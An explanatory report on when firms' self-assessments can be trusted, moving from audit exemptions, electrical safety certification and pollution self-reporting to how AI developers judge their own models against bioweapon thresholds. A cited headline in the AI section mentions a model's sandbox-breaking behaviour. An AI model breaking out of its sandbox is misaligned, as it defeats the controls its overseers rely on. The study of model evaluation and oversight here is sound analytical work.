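More than four in ten of the smallest companies said that their controls didn't work, though no auditor was required to give an opinion on them. That may reflect frankness, but small companies also often have worse controls, and larger ones may look better because their auditors find weaknesses early enough to fix before the end of the year. Among the smallest companies that reported ineffective controls in 2024, 69% had done so for four years in a row, compared with 11% among the largest. Many small companies evidently know that their controls are weak and don't fix them, perhaps because they can't afford to or see no need while nobody presses them.

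Restatement rates are similar for the smallest and middle-sized companies. In GAO's figures for 2014 to 2016, the exempt companies had a slightly lower rate, at 2.5% a year against 2.7%. This is only weak evidence that the auditor's opinion makes no difference, because many exempt companies have little or no revenue, so their accounts are simpler and harder to get wrong.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that about 9.3% of the exempt companies that declared their controls effective were wrong, according to Free Writings (2018), a law blog. With an auditor's attestation, the rate would be 5.8%, so an auditor would prevent a bit more than a third of the false declarations. Nobody inspected these companies' controls afterwards, so the researchers could identify only suspected cases.

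They also compared the money saved with the money lost. From 2007 to 2014, the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees. Over the same period, companies that failed to report weak controls, and so did not fix them, lost $719 million in operating performance. Their share prices also took longer to fall, by a total of $935 million. (Free Writings describes the sample as 5,302 companies, but it was probably 5,302 annual reports. The SEC quotes the study's estimate of the extra fee as $73,165 a year, and 5,302 times that is $388 million.)

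The exemption may not have been as bad a deal as these figures suggest. The $935 million is largely a transfer, because investors who bought at the inflated price lost roughly what the sellers gained. The $719 million is a real loss, but auditors would not have prevented all of it. If they stop only about 38% of false declarations, as the fall from 9.3% to 5.8% implies, they would have saved around $270 million, which is less than their fees. Unless the $719 million already allows for the false declarations auditors miss, the exemption may have saved roughly as much as it lost. Shareholders in every exempt company saved a little, but those in the few that misreported lost a lot.

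The 2020 exemption offers a cleaner comparison, because some companies lost the requirement while others kept it. A 2024 working paper by Jennifer McCallen and colleagues, which the SEC cites, found that many newly exempt companies stopped getting the auditor's opinion, but they reported weaknesses about as often as companies that still needed one, and the quality of their accounts did not measurably decline. Auditors had examined many of these companies' controls only a year or two earlier, so any decline may take longer to appear. The companies also had less than $100 million in revenue, so the result may not hold for larger, more complex ones.

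### The American refusal of 2010

When the European Commission asked the United States to accept manufacturers' own declarations for low-risk electrical products, OSHA, the workplace safety agency, put 45 questions to the public and received 74 replies. It wanted to know whether workers would be as safe with these products as with equipment that independent laboratories had approved.

American law allowed OSHA to adopt the European method only if there was substantial evidence that it would give workers a "high degree of protection". OSHA was willing to consider either valid statistics that linked the method directly to low injury rates, or an examination of how the system worked and whether its parts could be relied on to catch dangerous products. For an alarm that warns crane operators about power lines, for example, OSHA could look at whether cranes with the alarm hit fewer lines, or test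 whether the alarm went off in time.

The declarations failed the first test for lack of data. The agency reported that commenters agreed no American or European data could accurately separate the safety of equipment approved by a third party from that of other equipment. It still compared national injury figures for 2005. Electrical equipment injured about 0.46 in every 100,000 American private-sector workers badly enough to keep them off work for at least three days. The nearest EU equivalent was 0.87 per 100,000, even though it counted only absences of more than three days.

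OSHA admitted this was a rough comparison. The American figure came from a survey of employers, while the European one combined insurance claims and employers' reports from different countries. The categories did not match, and neither figure showed how many of the injuries involved equipment that broke the rules. A worker who gets a shock from a badly maintained drill counts the same as one whose drill was dangerous when it left the factory. The gap is a reason for caution, as OSHA said, but it is weak evidence of whether laboratories test equipment better than manufacturers do.

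The European Commission pointed to hospital data from six countries in which faulty electrical products accounted for at most 1,243 injuries among about 956,000 recorded accidents, or roughly one in 770. OSHA replied that the absolute number mattered more than the share. Without comparable American data, neither number shows which system is safer.

The Commission also said that only one electrical product had caused a fatal accident in the EU in ten years, and that it was a steam iron an independent body had tested. The manufacturer had changed the iron during production. OSHA complained that the Commission had not explained where it had looked for deaths. It also used the case to argue for factory inspections, which its own laboratories carry out but European authorities rarely do. If the story is true, it supports both sides, because the outside test did not prevent the death but a later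 factory inspection might have.

European trade bodies sent other evidence that safety was good or improving. Danish industry reported fewer accidents with electrical equipment and installations between 1998 and 2007, and Sweden's electrical safety board reported fewer sales bans. Neither compared its figures with figures for products that laboratories had approved. Computer makers argued that their products were especially safe. Hewlett-Packard said that there had been no American recall of a desktop computer, workstation or server since 1990. OSHA answered that there had been 60 recalls of laptops, printers, telephones and similar equipment since 2003, and that a desktop computer had since been recalled too. It did not say how many of the recalled products had a laboratory's approval, though any that did would count against its own system.

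On the second test, OSHA objected that authorities catch bad products too late, and cited joint European checks on lamps and extension cords. Of 226 lamps, 162 failed a technical requirement and 74 had serious hazards. Of 210 extension cord sets, about 58% were dangerous enough to justify a ban or recall. Several commenters pointed out that authorities had chosen these products partly because they already caused trouble. OSHA replied that this didn't matter, because the dangerous lamps had still reached the shops. That is fair, but we can't tell from these checks how many of the lamps a laboratory would have stopped.

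OSHA also lacked the powers a system of declarations needs. It can penalise an employer who uses unsafe equipment, but it can't ban, recall or confiscate the product, and only Congress could change that. American carmakers certify their own cars, but OSHA thought this was a weak comparison because the car industry has a few large, well-known manufacturers, for which a recall is extremely expensive. A small foreign maker of cheap electrical goods has less to lose and may be hard to find.

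Some companies suggested a compromise in which an independent laboratory would test a product but the manufacturer would certify it. OSHA refused because this would end the laboratories' regular factory inspections. Philips proposed that manufacturers test products under OSHA's supervision and that a laboratory still certify them. OSHA saw some merit in this but thought it would need too many staff.

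In its decision, OSHA wrote that it was not calling the European system deficient for the purposes it served in Europe. People who cite the refusal as proof that self-declaration is unsafe tend to leave this out. The burden of proof was on the declarations, so the lack of good data counted against them. OSHA did not apply the same injury test to its own laboratories. It relied on its 1988 finding that approval by these laboratories would protect workers, and on having received no contrary evidence since.

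### What the laboratories' own figures show

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests and certifies products for a fee, told OSHA that 45% of lighting products, 31% of appliances, 16% of information technology products and 14% of fire protection equipment failed when manufacturers first submitted them. UL estimated that at least 20% of the products it received would have gone on sale with faults if it had not checked them.

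In one respect this is a close comparison, because the manufacturer thought a particular product was ready to submit and an outsider then found a fault in it. But some manufacturers may submit an early design because they want the laboratory to find its faults. Without the laboratory, they might have done more testing themselves, as the Commission argued, and the final product would not necessarily have had the same faults.

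UL also said that it had done more than 25,000 investigations of installed equipment without outside certification, and that 63% of the products it reviewed had safety deficiencies. Bureau Veritas, another testing company, wrote that more than half of the roughly 5,000 products it tested in Asia each year broke European or American rules. A trade association for laboratories sent the results of a survey answered by six of its members.

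All this evidence came from companies that would get more business if the law required more outside testing. It could still be accurate, but UL did not explain its methods, and OSHA treated Bureau Veritas's figure as anecdotal. The bigger problem is that none of these submissions compared the failure rate of uncertified goods with that of certified ones. If 63% of uncertified equipment has deficiencies, the rate for certified equipment could be 5% or 50%, and the case for paying laboratories to certify it is stronger if the rate is 5%.

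A better study would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could buy 200 certified and 200 self-declared heaters in the same price range, remove the marks and send them to a laboratory that had approved none of them. But careful manufacturers may be more likely to pay for certification, so some of the difference between the two groups could be due to the manufacturers rather than to certification. Norway's agency avoided this problem by selecting firms at random.

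### The price of a second opinion

GAO examined 98 companies that lost their exemption from the auditor's attestation between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees often began to rise the year before, as companies prepared, and levelled off after the change. The sample is too small to represent all companies, and the figure excludes the time companies' own staff spend on the work. Large companies pay more in total, but the cost is a greater burden for small ones. An audit committee member at one company told GAO that the company's auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024.

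The SEC estimates that less than 6% of exempt companies voluntarily bought the auditor's opinion in 2024. This suggests that most managers think it isn't worth the money, but investors in general may also benefit, because they may trust the market more when auditors check companies' controls. A manager with something to hide also has a particular reason not to pay for a check.

OSHA estimated that a system of declarations for electrical goods could cost it hundreds of times as much as its laboratory programme. That estimate covers only the agency's own spending, so part of the difference arises because manufacturers pay the laboratories. It also assumed a serious effort to police the market, whereas most EU countries had fewer than ten inspectors for the directive on electrical equipment.

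In May 2026, the SEC proposed exempting about 1,596 more companies from the auditor's attestation, roughly 60% of those that still need one. The companies left under the full rules would account for 93.5% of the value of publicly held shares. Commenters disagreed about whether to exempt so many, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, a law firm's summary. Some submitted research that found no detectable harm to reporting quality from earlier exemptions, but the researchers warned against extending that result.

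At GAO's median of $219,000 each, exempting the 1,596 companies would save them roughly $350 million a year. If false declarations rose from 5.8% to 9.3%, as Ge and colleagues' figures suggest, there would be about 56 more a year, so the audits would cost around $6 million for each false declaration they prevent. If McCallen and colleagues' result holds instead, there would be hardly any more false declarations. Both studies looked mainly at companies much smaller than the ones the SEC wants to exempt. Larger companies pay higher fees, but they also tend to have better controls and more analysts watching them, and the SEC itself warns that past research may be a poor guide to the effects.

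## When do firms have reason to judge themselves honestly?

A firm has reason to judge itself honestly if outsiders treat its silence as bad news, or if it is likely to lose more by lying than it gains. In practice, people often don't assume the worst when a firm stays silent, and a heavy penalty does little to deter lying when hardly anyone gets caught. American chemical companies that promised to police themselves without outside checks cleaned up no faster than companies that had made no such promise. Factories were more likely to keep similar promises when regulators watched them closely.

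### Why silence can be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued, in separate papers, that a firm with good news will publish it even if no law requires it to. They reasoned that this puts pressure on firms with slightly worse news to publish too, and so on until only the worst firms stay silent.

Suppose a third of roof-tile makers produce good tiles, worth £90 a square metre to a buyer. Another third produce middling tiles worth £60, and the rest produce poor ones worth £30. The tiles look alike, but each maker knows how good its own are and can prove it with a free test certificate. If nobody shows a certificate, buyers will pay the average value, £60. The makers of good tiles can then show their certificates and charge £90. Buyers now know that any tile without a certificate is middling or poor, so they will pay only £45 for it. At that price, the makers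 of middling tiles also gain by showing their certificates and charging £60. Only the poor tiles are left without certificates, so buyers pay £30 for them.

Economists call this process unravelling. If it always worked, there would be little need for disclosure laws, because buyers would learn the quality of every tile from either its certificate or the lack of one. But it works only if buyers know that makers have the information, buyers work out what a missing certificate means, and nobody can fake a certificate.

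### Where the argument breaks down

If half the buyers assume that tiles without a certificate are average, they will pay £60 a square metre for them, while the others pay £30. By staying silent, a maker of poor tiles then earns £45 a square metre on average instead of £30. The trusting buyers pay twice what the tiles are worth.

Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, pointed out in 1985 that a firm may also be silent because it has nothing to disclose. Suppose there are 600 tile makers, 200 of each quality, and half of each group have never tested their tiles. The 200 makers whose tests gave a good or middling result show their certificates. Of the 400 silent makers, 300 have untested tiles worth £60 on average and 100 know their tiles are poor. A tile without a certificate is therefore worth £52.50 on average. Buyers who reason perfectly will pay that much, so the 100 makers that know their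 tiles are poor get £22.50 more than the tiles are worth.

In practice, it is often unclear why a firm has disclosed nothing. When an American company reports no cyberattack, for example, investors can't tell whether it suffered none, judged one immaterial or failed to notice one.

A law that makes firms publish all their test results would expose the 100 makers, but it could also discourage testing. Without the law, an untested maker that runs a test can publish a good result and hide a bad one. It will get £90, £60 or £52.50 a square metre with equal probability. That averages £67.50, which is £15 more than it gets without a certificate. With the law, buyers know that a tile without a certificate is untested, and they will pay £60 for it. A test would now bring £90, £60 or £30, which also averages £60, so the maker has no reason to pay for one. A duty to disclose may need to come with a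 duty to test. EU toy manufacturers have something like this, since they must analyse a toy's hazards as well as keep a file on them.

The certificates also have to be reliable. If makers are free to print "lasts fifty years" on the box, they all will, and buyers will learn nothing. Grossman and Milgrom explained why a firm might not hide the truth, but something else has to stop it from lying.

### Most people are too trusting of silence

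*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument with a simple game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders could stay silent but could not lie. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, a sender with a 5 should show it, then so should one with a 4, and so on, so a receiver who sees nothing should guess 1.

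Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback, so senders could profit from hiding bad news. How much senders withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to guess, and on average those expectations were accurate.

The game was much easier than reading a company's annual report. Receivers knew that the sender had a number, could not misreport it and wanted them to guess high. If people trust silence too much even under those conditions, they will probably also do so when a firm might have nothing to report. But some real readers get plenty of feedback. A professional investor sees share prices every day and may quickly learn when to distrust a firm's silence, while a parent who buys a toy will probably never find out whether its paint contained lead.

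An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company doesn't disclose something. The simplest way may be to make the omission visible. Comply or explain does this, but only for companies that admit departing from the code.

### When a lie pays

Economists usually analyse lying to a regulator in the same way as other offences, following Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. Let G be what the firm gains from a false statement, p the chance that somebody detects it, and F the penalty if they do. A firm that cares only about money will lie if

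G > p × F.

Suppose a paint factory must declare each year that its fumes are below a legal limit. Its fumes exceed the limit, and the filter it needs would cost $200,000 a year. If the chance of detection is 10% and the penalty is $1 million, the expected penalty is $100,000, so lying saves the factory $100,000 on average. The regulator can remove this gain by doubling either the chance of detection to 20% or the penalty to $2 million.

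Raising the penalty is usually cheaper than hiring inspectors, but it becomes hopeless when detection is rare.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to cancel a $200,000 gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | $400,000 |
| 10% | $2 million |
| 1% | $20 million |
| 0.1% | $200 million |

If the company that owns the factory is worth $30 million, it cannot pay more than that. At a 0.1% chance of detection, its expected penalty can never exceed $30,000, whatever fine legislators set. A ruinous fine also makes the company less likely to pay at all, because courts may hesitate to bankrupt it over a missing filter, and it will spend far more on lawyers and on hiding the evidence.

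A higher chance of detection does not help much either if the penalty is trivial. That is probably why the Norwegian agency's letters to importers had no effect, since a first offence normally brought only a warning.

The penalty includes lost customers as well as fines. A well-known fridge brand would lose sales for years if inspectors exposed a false declaration, whereas an anonymous seller of €10 gadgets can reappear under another name. This may be one reason the fridges did so much better in European tests.

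The formula treats the firm as one person, which can be misleading. The manager who signs the declaration may collect a bonus this year and leave before anyone measures the fumes. The company then pays the fine, so F may be close to zero for that manager even if the fine is large. The formula also leaves out conscience, and many people won't sign a false statement even if they would profit from it. And it has little to do with honest mistakes. Engineers who have put a sensor in the wrong place don't know they have anything to hide, so a penalty can only encourage them to take more care.

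### A discount for owning up

A regulator can also offer a lower penalty to firms that report themselves. Suppose 100 factories have broken the limit, each has a 10% chance of being caught, and the penalty is $2 million. Inspectors catch ten of the factories, which pay $20 million in total. If the regulator charges $199,000 to any factory that confesses, each factory does slightly better by confessing than by risking an expected penalty of $200,000, and together they pay $19.9 million. A factory deciding whether to break the limit still expects to pay about $200,000, so the discount barely weakens deterrence.

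*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identified two advantages of such schemes. The authorities save money because they don't have to detect firms that report themselves, and those firms pay a smaller sum for certain instead of risking a much larger one. In the example, the regulator also hears about 90 factories it would otherwise have missed and can make them fit filters.

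The discount works only because factories fear being caught by inspectors. If the chance of detection fell to 0.1%, a factory that stayed silent would pay $2,000 on average, and the regulator could not charge much more than that for a confession. The regulator must also keep looking for factories that stay silent, or soon none will confess.

In American enforcement on financial controls, companies that restated their accounts have apparently been penalised more often if they had admitted weak controls. A company's lawyers might reasonably conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

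### Factories that promised to police themselves

Since the mid-1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived the punitive part of a penalty for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. It also expects these companies to keep looking for problems.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment.

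The deterrence formula predicts the surveillance result. The threat result is harder to reconcile with it, because a threat should raise the expected penalty. Companies that sign up under threat may mainly want to placate the regulator, while those that volunteer may already have meant to improve. Threats may also spoil the goodwill of managers who would have obeyed anyway. The study cannot fully separate these explanations because the EPA did not choose at random which facilities to watch or threaten.

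Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promises, so self-policing worked worst at the facilities that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can make good use of a firm's wish to behave well but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

A regulator could respond by letting only firms with a good record assess themselves, which the EU does not do for CE marking. But a record takes time to build up, and it is only as reliable as the inspections behind it, since a firm that has never been inspected has no violations on record.

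### The chemical industry without outside checks

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company suffered for the others' accidents. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to join.

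Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox (2000) examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

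The codes were also vague about results. One called for companies to keep reducing waste and releases but did not say by how much. King and Lenox pointed out that a company could meet this requirement either by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices.

Supporters of such programmes had reason to think Responsible Care could work anyway, because companies met regularly and could teach one another how to pollute less. Executives from the worst companies might also feel ashamed in front of their peers, and people who talked about the environment at every meeting might come to care about it. Sceptics expected dirty companies to join for the publicity and then do little.

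To find out who was right, King and Lenox collected data on 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of these companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the facilities. The researchers weighted emissions by how dangerous each chemical was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of its size in the same line of business.

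Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. So there is some evidence that the programme did harm, but it is much safer to conclude that it did no measurable good.

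The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. But their models explain only a small part of the differences in improvement, and the study did not measure accidents or worker safety, which the codes also covered. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

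Responsible Care lacked a public rule, public reasons and outside checks, so it is not a pure test of self-assessment. A better comparison may be the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could report its findings to the government's nuclear regulator and had done so twice. In one case, the regulator did its own inspection and ordered the plant to shut down. But the nuclear industry had far fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between them, so sanctions may not fully explain the institute's greater success.

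King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier. The chemical industry later moved in this direction. It replaced its codes with a new management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

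### Were the emissions figures true?

King and Lenox judged the companies by self-reported figures. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed chemicals to the EPA's public Toxics Release Inventory. A chemical company that wanted to look cleaner could have installed new equipment or changed the numbers it reported.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the inventory with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. Factories had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops in the concentration of the same chemicals. The comparison is imperfect because the monitors may also pick up pollution from traffic or from factories too small to report.

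They therefore also used Benford's law, a pattern in many large sets of measurements in which about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who make up numbers tend to use the first digits more evenly. For lead and nitric acid, the monitors' readings followed the expected pattern better than the factories' reports did. This is a reason to investigate those reports, but it doesn't prove that any particular factory lied. Rounding or guesswork could have the same effect.

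Factories can be badly wrong about their releases without lying, because many of them calculate the amounts instead of measuring them. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give the example of a factory that subtracts the amount of a chemical in its products from the amount it bought. Suppose a factory buys 1,000 tonnes of a solvent and estimates that 980 tonnes went into its products. It will report a release of 20 tonnes. If the estimate for its products is 1% too high, the true release is almost 30 tonnes, about half as much again as the factory reported.

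Reporting can also improve. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) applied Benford's law to reports on lead and found that they had become more accurate after the reporting rules changed. The paper called this improvement a puzzle.

The inventory shows why independent measurements are valuable even if they cover only part of what firms report. Without the monitors, a researcher could have checked the figures only for odd patterns within them, which a careful liar can avoid. The monitors also cost the same whether or not nearby factories are honest, and a factory that knows about them has a reason to report more carefully.

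### Does anybody use what firms disclose?

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that disclosure laws regularly fail and that this failure is inherent in the method. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred that required businesses, from pawnshops to dog breeders, to disclose something. One Illinois law requires lenders to explain how they calculate an interest refund under the "Rule of 78ths", in a sentence that most borrowers would not understand without a lawyer.

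Their main argument is that too many things have to go right. Legislators must correctly identify what people need to know and describe it clearly. The firm must interpret the law properly, collect the information and present it well, though it may not want to. Then the reader must notice the information, understand it and use it to make a better decision. If each of these eight steps had an 80% chance of success, independent of the others, all eight would succeed only about 17% of the time.

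Readers are the weakest part of this process. Many people don't want to study the terms of a loan or the risks of an operation, and some can't follow the numbers. A person might read one disclosure carefully, but not the hundreds that arrive each year from banks, shops and doctors.

Disclosure laws have drawbacks too, even if nobody reads the disclosures. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think the worst may be that these laws crowd out better regulation, because a legislator can claim to have dealt with a problem without banning anything or spending much money. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In a later essay, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) urged policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then look seriously for something that would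 help.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had already set out a more hopeful view in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They agreed that many disclosure systems fail, but thought that others succeed when the information fits into decisions people already make. In their view, disclosure works only if readers change what they do and firms then respond. Los Angeles County, for example, makes restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Customers see a large letter A or C as they decide where to eat, and need no training to understand it. If enough of them avoid a restaurant with a C, its owner has a reason to clean the kitchen.

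Restaurant grades are a good answer to the claim that disclosure cannot be fixed, but health inspectors award them. If owners graded their own kitchens, most would probably give themselves an A, and customers would learn to ignore the grades. The example therefore shows that people can use a simple disclosure, but not that they can rely on a firm's own judgement.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is also narrower than their titles suggest. They criticise standard disclosures meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar choices. The argument applies better to funds that hold shares in hundreds of British companies than to an inspector who reads toys' technical files for a living and can order a recall if she finds a mistake. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of their book, treats the best design for disclosure as an open question.

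Both sides focus on the people who read disclosures, but having to disclose can also change how a firm behaves when nobody reads what it files. Norwegian importers had fewer violations the year after they filled in the agency's form, perhaps because it led some of them to look up the rules for the first time. But an official did read the forms, so fear of an inspection may explain part of the improvement.

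### Conditions for honest self-assessment

The evidence suggests five conditions under which a firm's own judgement is likely to be reliable. Some have more support than others, and no study has tested all five together.

1. The rule is clear, and the firm did not write it. Anyone with the equipment can repeat the pull test on a toy's wheel. Under Responsible Care, members set their own targets for reducing waste, so hardly any company could fail. Many British companies fell short of a vague provision on employees and suppliers, but dozens also claimed to meet a simple one on pensions without showing that they did, so clarity is not enough by itself.

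2. Outsiders can discover errors. The EPA's monitors raised doubts about reported emissions that the reports alone might never have raised. In Norway, visits uncovered violations at far more firms than forms did. This condition has the strongest support, and without it no affordable penalty will deter a lie.

3. Somebody reads the disclosure and is able and willing to act on it. Players in the laboratory hid more when they expected the other side to be trusting. Morrison's shareholders tolerated a board without outside directors until they lost money. The reader need not be the public, and one competent inspector with the power to stop sales may be worth more than a million customers who never open the document.

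4. The expected penalty is larger than the gain. Responsible Care had never expelled anyone, and its members cleaned up no faster than other companies. American factories kept their promises more often under close surveillance. The penalty also has to reach the people who make the decision, and firms that confess should pay less than those that get caught.

5. Someone can stop or repair the harm after discovering the error. A company can correct its accounts, and a court can order it to compensate investors, although they may not get all their money back. If a factory sells 1,000 faulty heaters a month and inspectors find the fault after six months, 6,000 are already in people's homes, and a recall will reach only some of them in time. Nobody can recall a fire. OSHA rejected manufacturers' declarations partly for this reason. The case for this condition rests more on logic than on measurement,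 but it is a strong one, because a penalty after the event deters a firm only up to the value of what it owns. If a mistake could cause $10 billion of damage and the firm is worth $100 million, the firm stands to lose at most 1% of what it puts at risk.

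## What do AI developers decide for themselves, and what must they publish?

The companies that build the most capable AI models set their own danger thresholds, test their models against those thresholds and decide whether to release the models. California requires the largest of these companies to publish their policies and summaries of their risk assessments, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Companies do not need either state to approve their conclusions. EU officials have more power to overrule a developer, but the developer usually still makes the first judgement.

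Three leading developers, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), have each published a safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. These policies call for safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability. Checking whether a model could help somebody build a weapon is much harder than weighing a warehouse's contents to see whether they exceed fifty tonnes.

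### One decision about biological weapons

In September 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions, is for customers the company has vetted. Before the release, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had crossed CB-2, a threshold concerning new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if a team could use it to do everything from designing a weapon to spreading it, when they would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The team might have, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

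Nobody can test this directly without building the weapon, so the company gathers indirect evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report of more than 200 pages that accompanied the release, describes one of several exercises in which outside and in-house experts tried to plan an attack with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given a model a 4, the score for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

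Another exercise used a defensive task as a stand-in, giving five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the others', and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These results are not very reassuring, since the threshold is about whether a model can replace a specialist.

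Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, because it produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and often made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Some of its calculations were wrong by a factor of ten, and some of its figures were guesses. Its answers also dismissed practical obstacles until a user challenged them. When Anthropic's own science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help, their plans were only marginally feasible. The company admitted some uncertainty about its conclusion.

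Anthropic avoided a similar decision about whether the model had crossed a lower threshold, CB-1, which covers helping people with basic scientific training to make a known weapon. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 mark the company had set. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be fully confident either way, and treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold. A developer can leave this question open if it is willing to apply the safeguards anyway.

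The safeguards include software filters that block dangerous requests, checks on customers who want exemptions, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. The filters on Fable 5.2, the version that followed in November, block most biology research tasks, and an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

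The CB-2 decision may have changed less than one would expect. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of biological work and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It had already chosen wider biology restrictions for Fable 5.1.

None of the exercises had a pass mark for CB-2 as a whole. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the decision rests mostly on the model's failings in exercises with people. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the November model had not crossed CB-2 either, but asked what higher number would have changed the company's mind. Anthropic's experts knew what each score from 0 to 4 meant, but not how many high scores would mean that a model had crossed CB-2. A toy manufacturer, by comparison,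 knows how much force a wheel must withstand before testing it.

### Who decides at the three companies?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether its plans for the model can go ahead. They send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

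At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards. It can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its protections, but the company's leadership decides, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that an unreleased model might have reached Critical in cybersecurity.

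Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels" and, since April, also "tracked" levels in some areas. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a service that follows changes in companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before the company releases a model widely. A safety case is a documented argument that the model is safe enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on AI risk, calls the April version an improvement but its new governance section thin.

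| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of framework | July 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group | An internal governance body |
| Standard of proof | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | An explicit decision that the risk is acceptable |
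| Role of outsiders | Must review the risk report in some cases | Experts inform the process | Take part "where required or appropriate" |

All three standards leave a great deal to the judgment of the person applying them, including what counts as a strong argument. None of the companies gives a probability of disaster that it would consider too high. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It also recommends its own standard for the whole industry, but does not promise to meet it unconditionally.

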